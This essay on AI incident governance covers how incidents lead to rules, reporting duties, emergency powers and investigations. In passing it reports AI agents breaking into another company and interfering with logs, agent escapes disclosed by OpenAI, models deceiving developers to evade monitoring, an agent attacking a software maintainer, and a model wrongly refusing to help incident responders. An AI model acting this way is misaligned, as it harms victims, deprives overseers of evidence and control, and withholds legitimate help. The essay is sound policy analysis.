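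The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI caused or nearly caused harm, recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). If both rates in the example also grew by 55 percent a year, the chance of a useful rule within three years would rise from 15 to 24 percent, but the chance within 18 months would rise only from 4 to 5 percent. Growth would also put about half of the three-year period's incidents in its last year, when a rule that takes a year to arrive would come too late to help.

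The chance *p* that an incident leads to a rule may also depend on earlier incidents. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) simulates competing AI providers, with the weight of an incident halving in about two rounds. A planner could copy this by giving each serious incident a score of 1 that halves every six months. If a second incident comes six months after the first, the first incident's score is 0.5, and lingering attention might raise *p* by half, from 0.3 to 0.45. But the first incident might instead have made people used to such events, in which case *p* should fall. Both effects have happened before. Repeated oil spills kept Congress interested, while a chatbot's empty threats became a joke.

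Incidents may not be independent either. A flaw in one widely used model could cause several incidents in the same week. If useful rules in the example always came in pairs but the average number of rules stayed the same, the chance of getting at least one would fall from 15 to 8 percent, because the second rule in each pair would not raise that chance. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* gives a reason not to assume too much clustering: two products built on the same model can fail very differently depending on their safeguards and how people use them.

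### Reactions that change what comes next

A useful rule should make later incidents rarer. *Supervision policies can shape long-term risk management in general-purpose AI models* (Cebrian, Gómez and Fernández Llorca, 2025) simulates a regulator that receives more reports of AI risks than it can handle. Each report it handles makes that type of risk less common, but the risk rises back by a fixed amount every month. If each report handled prevents half an incident a month, and the risk rises back by one incident a month, the regulator has to handle two reports a month to keep the risk steady.

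In the simulation, security and alignment problems became rarer because the regulator put them first, while neglected problems such as poor content moderation came back. This pattern results from assumptions chosen for the simulation, so it is not evidence about any real regulator. But it shows why a planner shouldn't assume a risk stays low once a rule exists.

If rules reduce risk while they are in force, earlier rules help more, but the formula gives the same value to a rule that takes effect two years before the deadline as to one that takes effect the day before. In the three-year example, a useful rule would be in force for only about two months on average, or four with preparation.

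Harmful reactions need a separate term, because a rule that fails to address the danger may do nothing, so the chance of a harmful rule is not 1 − *q*. Suppose governments produce half as many harmful rules as useful ones, or 0.042 a year. With a lag of one year, the chance of at least one harmful rule within three years is about 8 percent. If the harmful rules are emergency orders with almost no lag, the chance is 12 percent, not far below the 15 percent chance of a useful rule. The planner should also count reactions that are not binding rules, such as a programme to build AI faster, because *p* leaves them out.

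Finally, *T* itself depends on what governments do, so the first reaction to an incident can determine whether there is time for a better one. If transformative AI is 18 months away and a government pauses development for a year after an incident, the chance of a useful rule rises from 4 to 12 percent. If the government instead speeds up development, so that transformative AI arrives in two years instead of three, the chance falls from 15 to 8 percent.

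With all these changes, the planner would need a computer simulation instead of the formula. In each simulated month, the program would draw incidents at random, update the level of attention and determine whether a rule follows. Once a new rule's lag had passed, the program would adjust the incident rates and the time left. After thousands of runs, the planner could count how many produced a useful rule in time. The simulation would be more realistic, but the planner would have to guess many more inputs.

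### Preventing incidents removes warnings

A plan can change how governments react by changing which incidents happen. If developers get better at safety and prevent three quarters of minor incidents and half of serious ones, the chance of a useful rule in the three-year example falls from 15 to 7 percent, because governments have less to react to.

The example does not justify letting incidents happen. Incidents hurt people, and most of those in the example lead to no rule at all, so allowing one in the hope of getting a good law would be a bad bet. Safety work may also reduce the risk of catastrophe directly. If a useful rule would halve that risk, the safety work has to remove only about 4 percent of it by itself to make up for the warnings lost by preventing incidents.

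Whether the reaction to an incident makes later disasters less likely depends on what the developers fix. If an agent breaks into another company because it will do anything to get a high score, retraining it to care about permission might prevent both small and large disasters. Blocking the one website it attacked would prevent a repeat of that incident but leave the agent just as dangerous, and nobody outside the company that developed it would have learned anything.

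Near misses can give warning without causing harm. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) found that mature high-risk industries routinely look for near misses, but that no widely adopted system does this for AI. Laws also treat near misses inconsistently. The EU's AI Act defines a serious incident by harm that has already happened. California's SB 53 also covers some cases without harm, in which a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The deception doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to provoke it.

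The Hugging Face break-in had no known injuries, so under California's definition it would probably have been reportable only if officials decided that the agents' interference with logs met this condition.

But a near miss that only a regulator knows about is a weaker warning than a public disaster. Near-miss reports might raise *q* in the formula, because officials would understand the danger better, without raising *p* much. They would help most where an agency can already make rules without waiting for the public to get angry.

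### Penalties can teach developers to hide incidents

Suppose a teacher asks pupils to own up when they forget their homework, and about ten do so each week. She then announces a detention for everyone who owns up, and the next week only two do. The other eight may have forgotten their homework too and kept quiet to avoid the detention.

The economist Robert Lucas made a similar point in 1976 about the models that governments used to plan economic policy. For example, unemployment had tended to be lower when inflation was higher, so a government might have concluded that it could reduce unemployment by allowing more inflation. But once businesses and workers expected higher prices, they would change their behaviour, and the relationship could break down. This argument, now called the Lucas critique, is a warning against using past behaviour to predict the effects of a policy that gives people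 reasons to behave differently.

AI developers are often the first to know about an incident, and sometimes the only ones. A planner who estimates λ from past disclosures assumes that developers will disclose as much after the law changes as before. If new penalties led developers to hide half of the serious incidents that would otherwise have become public, the chance of a useful rule in the three-year example would fall from 15 to 10 percent. The official count of serious incidents would also halve, and the regulator might take the drop as proof that the penalties were working.

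A developer that cared only about money would compare the penalty for reporting an incident with the expected penalty for hiding it. Suppose the fine is $10 million for an incident it reports and $50 million for one it is caught hiding. If regulators discover a tenth of hidden incidents, hiding one costs an average of $5 million, so the developer hides it. Reporting is cheaper only if regulators discover more than a fifth of them. Real developers also care about their reputations, and employees may leak what the company hides, but either consideration could favor reporting or hiding.

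Aviation provides some evidence that people behave this way. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, had encouraged pilots to report near collisions since 1959, but it later concluded that many of them might be staying silent because they feared punishment for breaking a rule. Without their reports, it could not tell how often near collisions happened or why. It therefore offered immunity to people who reported them, from January 1968 to the end of 1971 according to *FAA History Lesson* (2007), a blog post quoting the agency's official chronology. The FAA now funds a confidential reporting system with limited immunity, run by NASA, so pilots do not have to report to the agency that could punish them.

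A pilot who reports a near collision was usually in danger too, whereas an AI developer may profit from the product that failed. Full immunity would remove one of the developer's reasons to prevent incidents. A planner who includes penalties therefore needs to estimate both how many incidents they prevent and how many they lead companies to hide.

Legal reporting duties help only if someone can catch a developer that ignores them. According to Sidhu and colleagues, California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The EU's deadlines range from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for most other harm. Automated monitoring will not reveal every incident. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people reported 38.3 percent of incidents.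 If an employer made those people afraid to speak, it might lose more than a third of its warnings.

Regulators can also discourage reports by ignoring them. In the simulation by Cebrian and colleagues, groups report more when the regulator handles a larger share of their reports than they expected, and less when it handles a smaller share. Expert reports became more common over time, while reports from ordinary users declined. A regulator that looked only at the reports it received could mistake that decline for a drop in users' problems.

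### Where the inputs could come from

Planners can estimate λ from public databases, but the totals depend heavily on what each database includes. The AI Incident Database had 362 incidents for all of 2025, while the OECD's monitor had 435 for January 2026 alone. According to Stanford HAI, human editors review each entry in the AI Incident Database, which favours prominent cases and the English-language press, whereas the OECD collects news reports automatically in many languages. An earlier version of the OECD's data also included hazards (events that could have led to harm) and reached 844 entries in a single month in early 2024.

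Cebrian and colleagues used that earlier data to project incidents and hazards up to 2030. Their worst case exceeds 2,500 a month, their average case is about 1,000, and in their best case strong regulation brings the number below its 2024 level. The researchers chose how strict regulation would be in each scenario, and a surge of incidents does not make it stricter. The projections also cover all recorded incidents, most of which would never make a legislature act.

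Data on serious incidents is much scarcer. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) examined incidents involving self-driving vehicles between 2014 and 2025 and rated 96 percent of them negligible or minor. Only three were "substantial". Three incidents in 12 years is a rate of 0.25 a year, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.05 to 0.73, even assuming the true rate never changed. Using those two rates for serious incidents in the three-year example gives a 6 percent chance of a useful rule at one end and 20 percent at the other.

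A plan can use forecasts where there are few records. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a Forecasting Research Institute survey from May and June 2026, the median expert gave a 62 percent chance that by the end of 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. If such an event did happen, the experts gave a 25 percent chance that it would happen by 2031. Multiplying the two gives a chance of about 16 percent by 2031, or roughly 0.03 such events a year.

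On the forecasting site Metaculus, the question *Before 2032, will we see an event precipitated by AI malfunction* covers events that cause at least 100 deaths or $1 billion of damage. In January 2025, its 135 forecasters gave a median of 75 percent, which implies about 0.2 events a year. That is around six times the experts' rate, probably in large part because the damage threshold is a hundred times lower.

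A planner has to use the same threshold for a serious incident in every input. If only disasters as large as those in the expert survey count, λ is about 0.03 instead of 0.5, and the chance of a useful rule within three years falls to about 5 percent. Such disasters should be more likely than a hacking incident to produce a rule, but they are too rare for a three-year plan to depend on. Even if *p* were 0.8, the chance would be under 7 percent.

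Data for *p* is harder to find, because nobody has counted how often comparable accidents lead to laws. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave a 50 percent chance that the United States, Britain or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. The invented inputs give a similar result, a 50 percent chance of some binding rule, useful or not, within four years. The match is mostly luck, because a government could restrict a release without any incident, and most binding rules do not restrict releases. A survey about the reaction to a specific incident would be a better guide.

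To estimate *q*, specialists could examine rules that followed past accidents and judge whether each would have prevented the accident that prompted it. They would also need to judge whether such rules would prevent the larger danger in the plan, since a rule can prevent a repeat of the last incident and still do little about a catastrophe.

The lag is the easiest input to research because laws have dates, but an average lag can be misleading. Suppose half of all rules take six months and the other half take 30 months, for an average of 18. If transformative AI is 18 months away, a model that uses the average gives no chance of a useful rule. A model that treats fast and slow rules as separate classes gives about a 4 percent chance, all of it from the fast rules.

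### Dividing effort between technical work and policy

The formula can help a safety team decide whether to spend its time on technical research or on preparing a rule. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 20 percent and a useful rule would halve it. With three years available, the overall risk is 18.5 percent without preparation and 17.3 percent with it, a relative reduction of about 6 percent. With 18 months, preparation lowers the risk from 19.6 to 18.9 percent, a relative reduction of about 3.5 percent.

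The team should compare these figures with what the same people could achieve through technical work. If technical work would remove 5 percent of the risk in either case, the team should prepare a rule when it has three years and do technical work when it has 18 months. A team that assumed it could not influence policy would see no benefit from preparing a rule and would choose technical work both times.

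But technical work takes time too. If 18 months were enough for only half of the technical gain, the team should prepare a rule in both cases. And if a useful rule would cut the risk by a tenth instead of half, preparation with three years available would remove only about 1 percent of the risk, and technical work would be much the better choice. The choice therefore depends as much on a rule's estimated effect as on its estimated chance of passing.

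The team would probably do some drafting and some technical work. Two people might write a good draft of a rule in a few months, and adding eight more would not make it five times as good. Technical work can also make a rule easier to pass. The prospect of substitutes helped governments agree to restrict CFCs, and a reliable tool for monitoring AI agents would give legislators something practical to require.

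### Isn't this false precision?

A sceptic could object, largely correctly, that multiplying several guesses produces another guess, and that writing it as "15 percent" makes it look like a measurement. If, for serious incidents, λ could be anywhere from 0.1 to 1, *p* from 0.1 to 0.6 and *q* from 0.2 to 0.7, then with three years available and everything else unchanged, the result could range from 5 to 59 percent.

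Asking experts may not narrow the range. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a three-round survey of 272 experts in late 2025. They gave 18 of 24 AI risks a more than 10 percent chance of catastrophic outcomes, such as over a million deaths or $100 billion of losses, within five years if nothing much changed. If those 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be at least 85 percent. Forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute's experts implied a chance of about 16 percent by 2031 for an event with the same financial threshold and a far lower threshold for deaths.

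The risks aren't independent, so 85 percent is too high. The studies also asked about different things. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the first study, explains that catastrophic harm could include the collapse of democratic norms or privacy. Still, a planner who used only one of these surveys could get a very different answer depending on which one they chose.

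Numbers are still useful because planners already make these guesses implicitly, and writing them down makes them easier to argue with. Someone who ignores government reactions has in effect set *p* to zero, and someone who expects the next incident to bring a good law has set both *p* and *q* close to one. Two people who disagree about whether to prepare a draft law may find that they agree about *p* and disagree only about how much time is left.

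Some conclusions also hold under large changes in the inputs. If the lag is longer than the time available, no value of λ, *p* or *q* will produce a rule in time. Doubling any one of the three has the same effect, so a team can work on whichever is easiest to improve. But if a small change in a guess reverses the decision, as it did when technical work became less effective, the team should treat the choice as open instead of trusting the formula.

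The more serious problem is that the formula may leave out something important, such as harmful reactions. A planner who forgot about them could calculate the chance of a useful rule perfectly and still be wrong about whether an incident would make the world safer. Experience will correct such mistakes slowly. If *p* is 0.3, three serious incidents will produce no rule about a third of the time, so a planner who saw this would still not know whether the original guess was too high.

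## What can be prepared before an incident?

In June 2026 the US government had no set procedure for checking Amazon's claim that Anthropic's Fable 5 was unsafe, and no law designed for suspending an AI model. It used export controls instead, and the public lost access to the model for 18 days. In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) argues that officials use blunt tools because they have no trusted way to evaluate advanced models and no proportionate remedies when they find a problem.

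Better tools are hard to build during an emergency. Chatham House concluded from the financial crisis, WannaCry and COVID-19 that crises speed up the use of existing mechanisms but rarely create new ones. Preparation can save time and help a rule fit the danger, but it can't make a president willing to sign a law. In the earlier numerical example, those two improvements raised the chance of a useful rule.

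### Drafted laws and dormant agreements

A bill drafted before an incident saves legislators time, as happened with the drug and oil spill laws. It is more likely to address the danger well if its drafters had that kind of incident in mind.

Chatham House recommends doing the same for international agreements. Governments would negotiate a "dormant" agreement in calm conditions and leave it unapproved until a crisis made it acceptable. Its example is the 2016 Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol, which limits hydrofluorocarbons, gases that replaced CFCs but warm the climate. The United States had led work on a draft years before enough countries were ready to agree. Countries also held informal talks to try out ideas without committing themselves. The amendment is evidence that a draft can survive a long wait, but because no sudden disaster led to it, it doesn't show whether a crisis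 would get a draft adopted.

Chatham House says a dormant agreement needs three things. Governments have to settle its scope, main duties and wording. They should write it in separate parts, so that they can adopt the ones that suit the crisis. And existing bodies should be able to monitor or enforce it. An AI agreement might have one part on warning other governments, one on sharing logs and one on suspending models. After an incident like the Hugging Face break-in, governments could adopt the first two even if they were still arguing about the third.

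Chatham House's proposal for a dormant agreement would let governments postpone the hardest questions, such as who pays and how much sovereignty each country gives up. This makes drafting easier, but disagreement about sovereignty kept governments from adopting a reactor safety treaty soon after Chernobyl. A dormant agreement would save drafting time after an incident without resolving that disagreement.

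Draft laws also go out of date. California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) points out that a few months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model, and that the final training run for its base model apparently cost less than $6 million. Anyone who had saved SB 1047 for use after the next incident would have had to rewrite it. Winter and Bullock would let an agency define and update which models a law covers, although legislators would then have less control over the law's scope.

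### Emergency powers

Even legislation drafted before an incident still has to pass, and officials may need to act the same week the incident happens. Chatham House proposes emergency powers that take effect when an incident meets conditions set in advance. Officials could then demand data from a company, restrict a system temporarily and contact other governments, subject to court review.

Without rules prepared in advance, a government has to improvise. When the White House intervened over Claude Mythos Preview, it had no specific authority to block a model and no threshold for doing so, according to Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*. Dean Ball, who had advised the Trump administration on AI, called the result "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime". Lawfare relays a similar argument that export controls already work as a kill switch for advanced AI and raise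 serious due-process problems. A law written before an incident could require the government to show a company its evidence and let the company reply.

Officials could abuse emergency powers, so Winter and Bullock left them out of their proposals. They cite the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, in which the government appeared to use powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime to punish an American company over a contract. They also admit that a government might need to take the same actions quickly in a real emergency. One compromise would be a power to suspend a model for two weeks, after which the suspension would end unless a court extended it. Two weeks would be long enough to contain many incidents but too short for a president to do much damage to a company by misusing the power.

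China has gone further than most countries in planning for AI emergencies. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, report that its 2025 national emergency plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Chinese law divides the handling of any emergency into four phases:

1. **Prevention and preparedness**, such as agreeing on safeguards and ways to contact officials.
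2. **Monitoring and early warning**, such as testing models for dangerous abilities.
3. **Response and rescue**, such as restricting access to a model.
4. **Recovery and reconstruction**, such as finding out what went wrong and changing the plan.

Guidance from September 2025 applies these phases to generative AI and sorts incidents into ten categories and four severity levels. In early 2026, when Chinese companies and local governments rushed to adopt an AI agent called OpenClaw, central regulators quickly restricted it at state-owned enterprises and government agencies. But Chinese rules mainly deal with harmful content and ordinary security problems, and Zhang and colleagues want regulators to require tests for catastrophic risks too. They compare this to fire-resistant building codes, which prevent fires rather than only limiting the losses, as a fire escape does.

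### Deciding when to involve other countries

Officials can lose days arguing about whether an incident is serious enough to tell other governments about. Escalation thresholds settle part of that argument beforehand. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) applied eight criteria to ten real or alleged incidents. The criteria cover whether AI was a cause, how bad the harm was, whether it crossed borders and whether anyone could reverse it. Some events, such as a developer losing control of a model, count as urgent before anyone has been hurt.

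The researchers sorted each incident into one of three groups. The espionage campaign that used Claude Code required international coordination, while an AI agent that publicly attacked a software maintainer for rejecting its code required only an alert. They discarded an alleged plot in India to use the poison ricin because nobody had confirmed that AI was involved. This is a little worrying, since an attacker who used AI to make a biological weapon might leave equally poor evidence of AI involvement.

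Existing laws often don't require an incident to be reported until it causes harm. Under California's SB 53, the theft of a model's weights (the numbers a thief could copy to run the model) must be reported only if it leads to harm such as death or injury. The developer may know about the theft immediately but never learn what the thief did next. By contrast, countries must notify the World Health Organization of even a single case of smallpox, because waiting for more cases would defeat the purpose of reporting. Gomez and colleagues suggest treating the theft of a powerful model the same way.

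Laws also tend to treat each incident separately. At the height of the Grok scandal, the chatbot produced about 6,700 sexualized images an hour. An official who judged each image separately could have missed how serious the problem was. European financial rules already require companies to assess computer failures with the same cause together.

The test was small and relied on judgement calls that others might make differently. It provides stronger evidence that current triggers have gaps than that the eight criteria would close them.

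### Reports and investigators

Thresholds are useless if officials don't know what has happened. Anthropic used its model Mythos internally for about a month before the US government knew about it, according to a comment by Dave Kasten that Hashim quotes in *The best AI bill yet may not get far*. After the Hugging Face break-in, an OpenAI employee told TIME that the incident felt like "a big warning shot" to outsiders, but that inside the company "related incidents have been happening for a while". Saunders also notes in *AIPolitics 25* that OpenAI disclosed some earlier escapes that nobody outside the company had caught.

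A government can't base its plans on voluntary disclosure, though such disclosure deserves some credit. Gomez and colleagues explain why reporting should be mandatory. A developer can see what its model did but often can't see the harm that followed, while a hospital or police force can see the harm without knowing its cause. Somebody has to combine this information, and developers have the least reason to volunteer what they know.

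Reporting can take little work. The Biden administration proposed a rule that, according to Winter and Bullock, would have required about five companies to each send an email every few months. The government later abandoned it. From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours. Protection for whistleblowers would help when a company stays silent. SB 53's new protections cover only employees whose job is to deal with catastrophic risks, so an engineer who happened to notice an escaped agent might have to rely on older laws that protect people who report lawbreaking.

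Officials can learn from a report that something happened, but finding out why takes an investigation. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, investigated the Hugging Face break-in. MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026) describes how they worked through 1.2 million stored entries and about 1,300 very long transcripts. They used AI agents, but the agents repeatedly left out evidence and were too confident in their conclusions. Some of the main findings emerged only after OpenAI supplied more complete data, which it could have refused to do.

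A standing investigator with a legal right to the logs would remove that obstacle. The House's new AI caucus lacks that right. *Policy Shock* proposes permanent expert agencies, which would need the same right to be effective for AI. International aviation rules require investigators to examine serious near misses to prevent accidents, without assigning blame. AI investigators could do the same and leave liability to the courts. American law keeps the National Transportation Safety Board's reports out of lawsuits for damages. This makes it easier for companies to be candid, but victims have to prove their case with other evidence.

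Chatham House proposes giving national AI safety institutes a formal role in emergencies, because the institutes already have experts and agreements with developers. They would be less suitable as the only investigators, because an institute that had tested a model before release and missed the fault would be investigating its own mistake.

### If-then commitments

Even with all the facts, people may disagree about what to do. An if-then commitment, as Karnofsky named it, is meant to settle this in advance by specifying both the evidence and the response. For example, if a model can help a beginner make a biological weapon, its developer must have strong protections against misuse and theft. People who disagree about when AI will become dangerous can still agree to such a commitment, because those who think it never will don't expect to have to act on it.

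The method has worked at least once. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it could not clearly rule out that the model had reached one of the danger thresholds in its safety policy. Without waiting for proof or an incident, it strengthened security and made the model harder to misuse.

The same company's policy also shows how a commitment can fail. Anthropic had promised to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate, but dropped the promise in February 2026. Zhang and colleagues report that it cited collective action problems, meaning that a pause by one company does little good if others carry on. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

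Anthropic's promise was tied to what its own models could do, but competition affected how hard it was to keep. Adding safeguards to Claude Opus 4 took some money and caused some inconvenience. An open-ended pause could have lost the company its competitive position, and the potential loss grew as other developers caught up. Because Anthropic had written the promise itself, it could also remove it whenever keeping it became too burdensome. METR's policy director worried that without fixed thresholds the risk could grow gradually, with no point at which anyone had to stop.

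After dropping the promise, Anthropic still paused training more than once later that year, but the company chose when those pauses ended.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that governments should put if-then commitments into law. If every developer in a country had to pause at the same threshold, none would fall behind the others by obeying, although they could still fall behind foreign rivals. A law would also help with companies that don't keep their promises. Of 20 companies that agreed in Seoul in 2024 to publish safety policies, eight had not done so. Outsiders should run the tests as well, because a developer will be tempted to find that its own most valuable product hasn't crossed the threshold.

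### Should governments wait for clearer evidence?

People who agree that AI could be dangerous still disagree about how much governments should do before the danger is obvious. Winter and Bullock want governments to avoid strict rules for now and build up their ability to regulate. They call this "radical optionality" because it keeps options open, and it is radical in that they would spend almost unlimited public money on it.

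They argue that governments predict technology badly. In 1992, for example, Congress passed a law on home audio recording that personal computers soon made mostly obsolete. Bad rules are also hard to remove. But hiring experts and setting up secure ways to share information takes years, so a government that waited for clear evidence before starting would be too late. They would require reports from developers, protect whistleblowers, pay for government testing and perhaps create a reserve of private experts to call on in an emergency. Most of this would be wasted if AI progress stalled, but they think even a 5 percent chance of helping with such an important technology would justify the expense.

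Dean Ball has defended waiting to regulate AI, including in an interview that Wiblin (2025) summarized in *Dean Ball on how AI is a huge deal*. Ball thinks superintelligence will very probably arrive within 20 years, but he is still cautious about regulation. He argues that a democratic government is "sort of meant to be reactive", responding to what its people want. He also thinks nobody knows enough yet about what they would be regulating.

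Ball's best example, in the full interview published by 80,000 Hours, is how future models will learn on the job. They might just keep a much longer record of what they have seen, and today's approach to governing them would still mostly make sense. But if they change themselves continually, regulators would learn much less from a test before release about how a model would behave a month later. A law based on the wrong assumption could commit a country to the wrong system for decades. Ball also fears that early rules could cripple open-source AI, which might become an important check on the power of a few companies.

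Dean Ball argues for waiting, but he makes exceptions for well-defined threats. Governments were right to adopt new encryption before anyone had built a quantum computer that could break the old kind, and he thinks biosecurity and cyberdefence need early work too. He opposed SB 1047 but later supported SB 53, partly because OpenAI's first reasoning model convinced him that progress would be fast. In May 2026 he and Ben Buchanan, a former adviser to Joe Biden, called for mandatory safety audits, according to AI Law Wiki (2026). He made his case for waiting before he joined OpenAI that July (FAI, *Dean Ball Joins OpenAI as Head of Strategic Futures*, 2026).

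If governments wait for evidence, it may come too late. Wiblin put this to Ball in the interview and added that early rules let governments learn from their mistakes before the stakes are highest. AI keeps changing, so its future may never be clear. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* notes that California passed SB 53, a fairly light transparency law, almost three years after ChatGPT came out. Legislators therefore seem unlikely to pass much stricter rules in under a year.

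Winter and Bullock's plan is only a partial answer, because a well-staffed agency still needs legal authority to act. If Congress has to grant that authority after the incident, the agency may be unable to act during the crucial months. If Congress grants it now, Ball's worry about committing too early still applies, but less strongly, because an agency can change its rules faster than Congress can. A law that applied only once independent tests found a specific danger would reduce the problem further. Ball could still object that legislators would choose the wrong test, but that is a better reason to review the tests every year or so than to have none.

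### Crying wolf and hoping for disaster

A team that spends its time preparing for incidents may start to see them everywhere. In the earlier example, there were four minor incidents a year and one serious incident every two years. If a team raised the alarm about all of them, only one alarm in nine would be about a serious incident, and officials would soon stop responding.

Exaggeration has the same effect. Willison (2026) reported that in September 2026 the software engineer Bryan Cantrill complained that warnings about AI and biological weapons leave too much to the imagination, and that he wanted to hear from biologists. A team can reasonably disagree with him about the danger and still have a specialist check its claims.

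Some harms are too constant for a simple alarm to be useful. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.07 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users, or more than 500,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Gomez and colleagues point out that if this counted as an international incident, the alarm would never stop, and if it didn't, officials would ignore a serious problem. They propose a method that banks use, which is to expect some fraud and take special action when losses rise above a set level. For AI, officials would act when the number of people affected rose unusually fast, but developers would first need to measure that number in the same way.

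The other hazard is that people who have spent two years on a bill that only a disaster could pass may start hoping for the disaster. They might then play down a company's good safety work, or describe an accident as worse than it was. Journalists and officials who noticed would have good reason to distrust them.

The team should always warn a developer about a flaw that is about to cause a scandal, even if the scandal would help the team's cause. Once the developer has fixed the flaw, the team should press it to publish what happened. It also helps to work on measures that are worth having even if nothing goes wrong, such as whistleblower protection, so that the team's success doesn't depend on anyone getting hurt.

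### The first days after an incident

The most urgent job is to preserve evidence. Companies routinely delete old logs, and OpenAI's agents interfered with theirs. On the first day, a team can write to ask the developer and the victims to keep the logs, the exact version of the model and the instructions it was following. If they refuse, the team can ask a regulator or a court to order them to.

Responders also need AI tools that won't block their work. Just Security reports that Hugging Face asked an American AI model to help analyse the break-in, but the model refused because its safeguards wrongly flagged the request as a hacking attempt. Developers could avoid this by approving emergency responders in advance and giving them accounts with fewer restrictions.

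Next, the team should publish what it knows about the cause and say clearly which parts are still guesses. Waiting for a complete account leaves time for a wrong one to spread, but a confident mistake would damage the team's credibility when it is most needed. If the incident crossed borders, experts from several countries should examine the evidence together if possible. People in those countries will find the result harder to dismiss as propaganda.

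The team can offer a fitting remedy only after it has done this. If an agent escaped because someone had misconfigured a network, the team might propose standards for isolating models during tests, with outside checks. It should ask whether its rule would have prevented this incident and would also prevent a worse one with the same cause. If no draft rule would do both, the team should say so and ask for restrictions with an expiry date while investigators finish their work.
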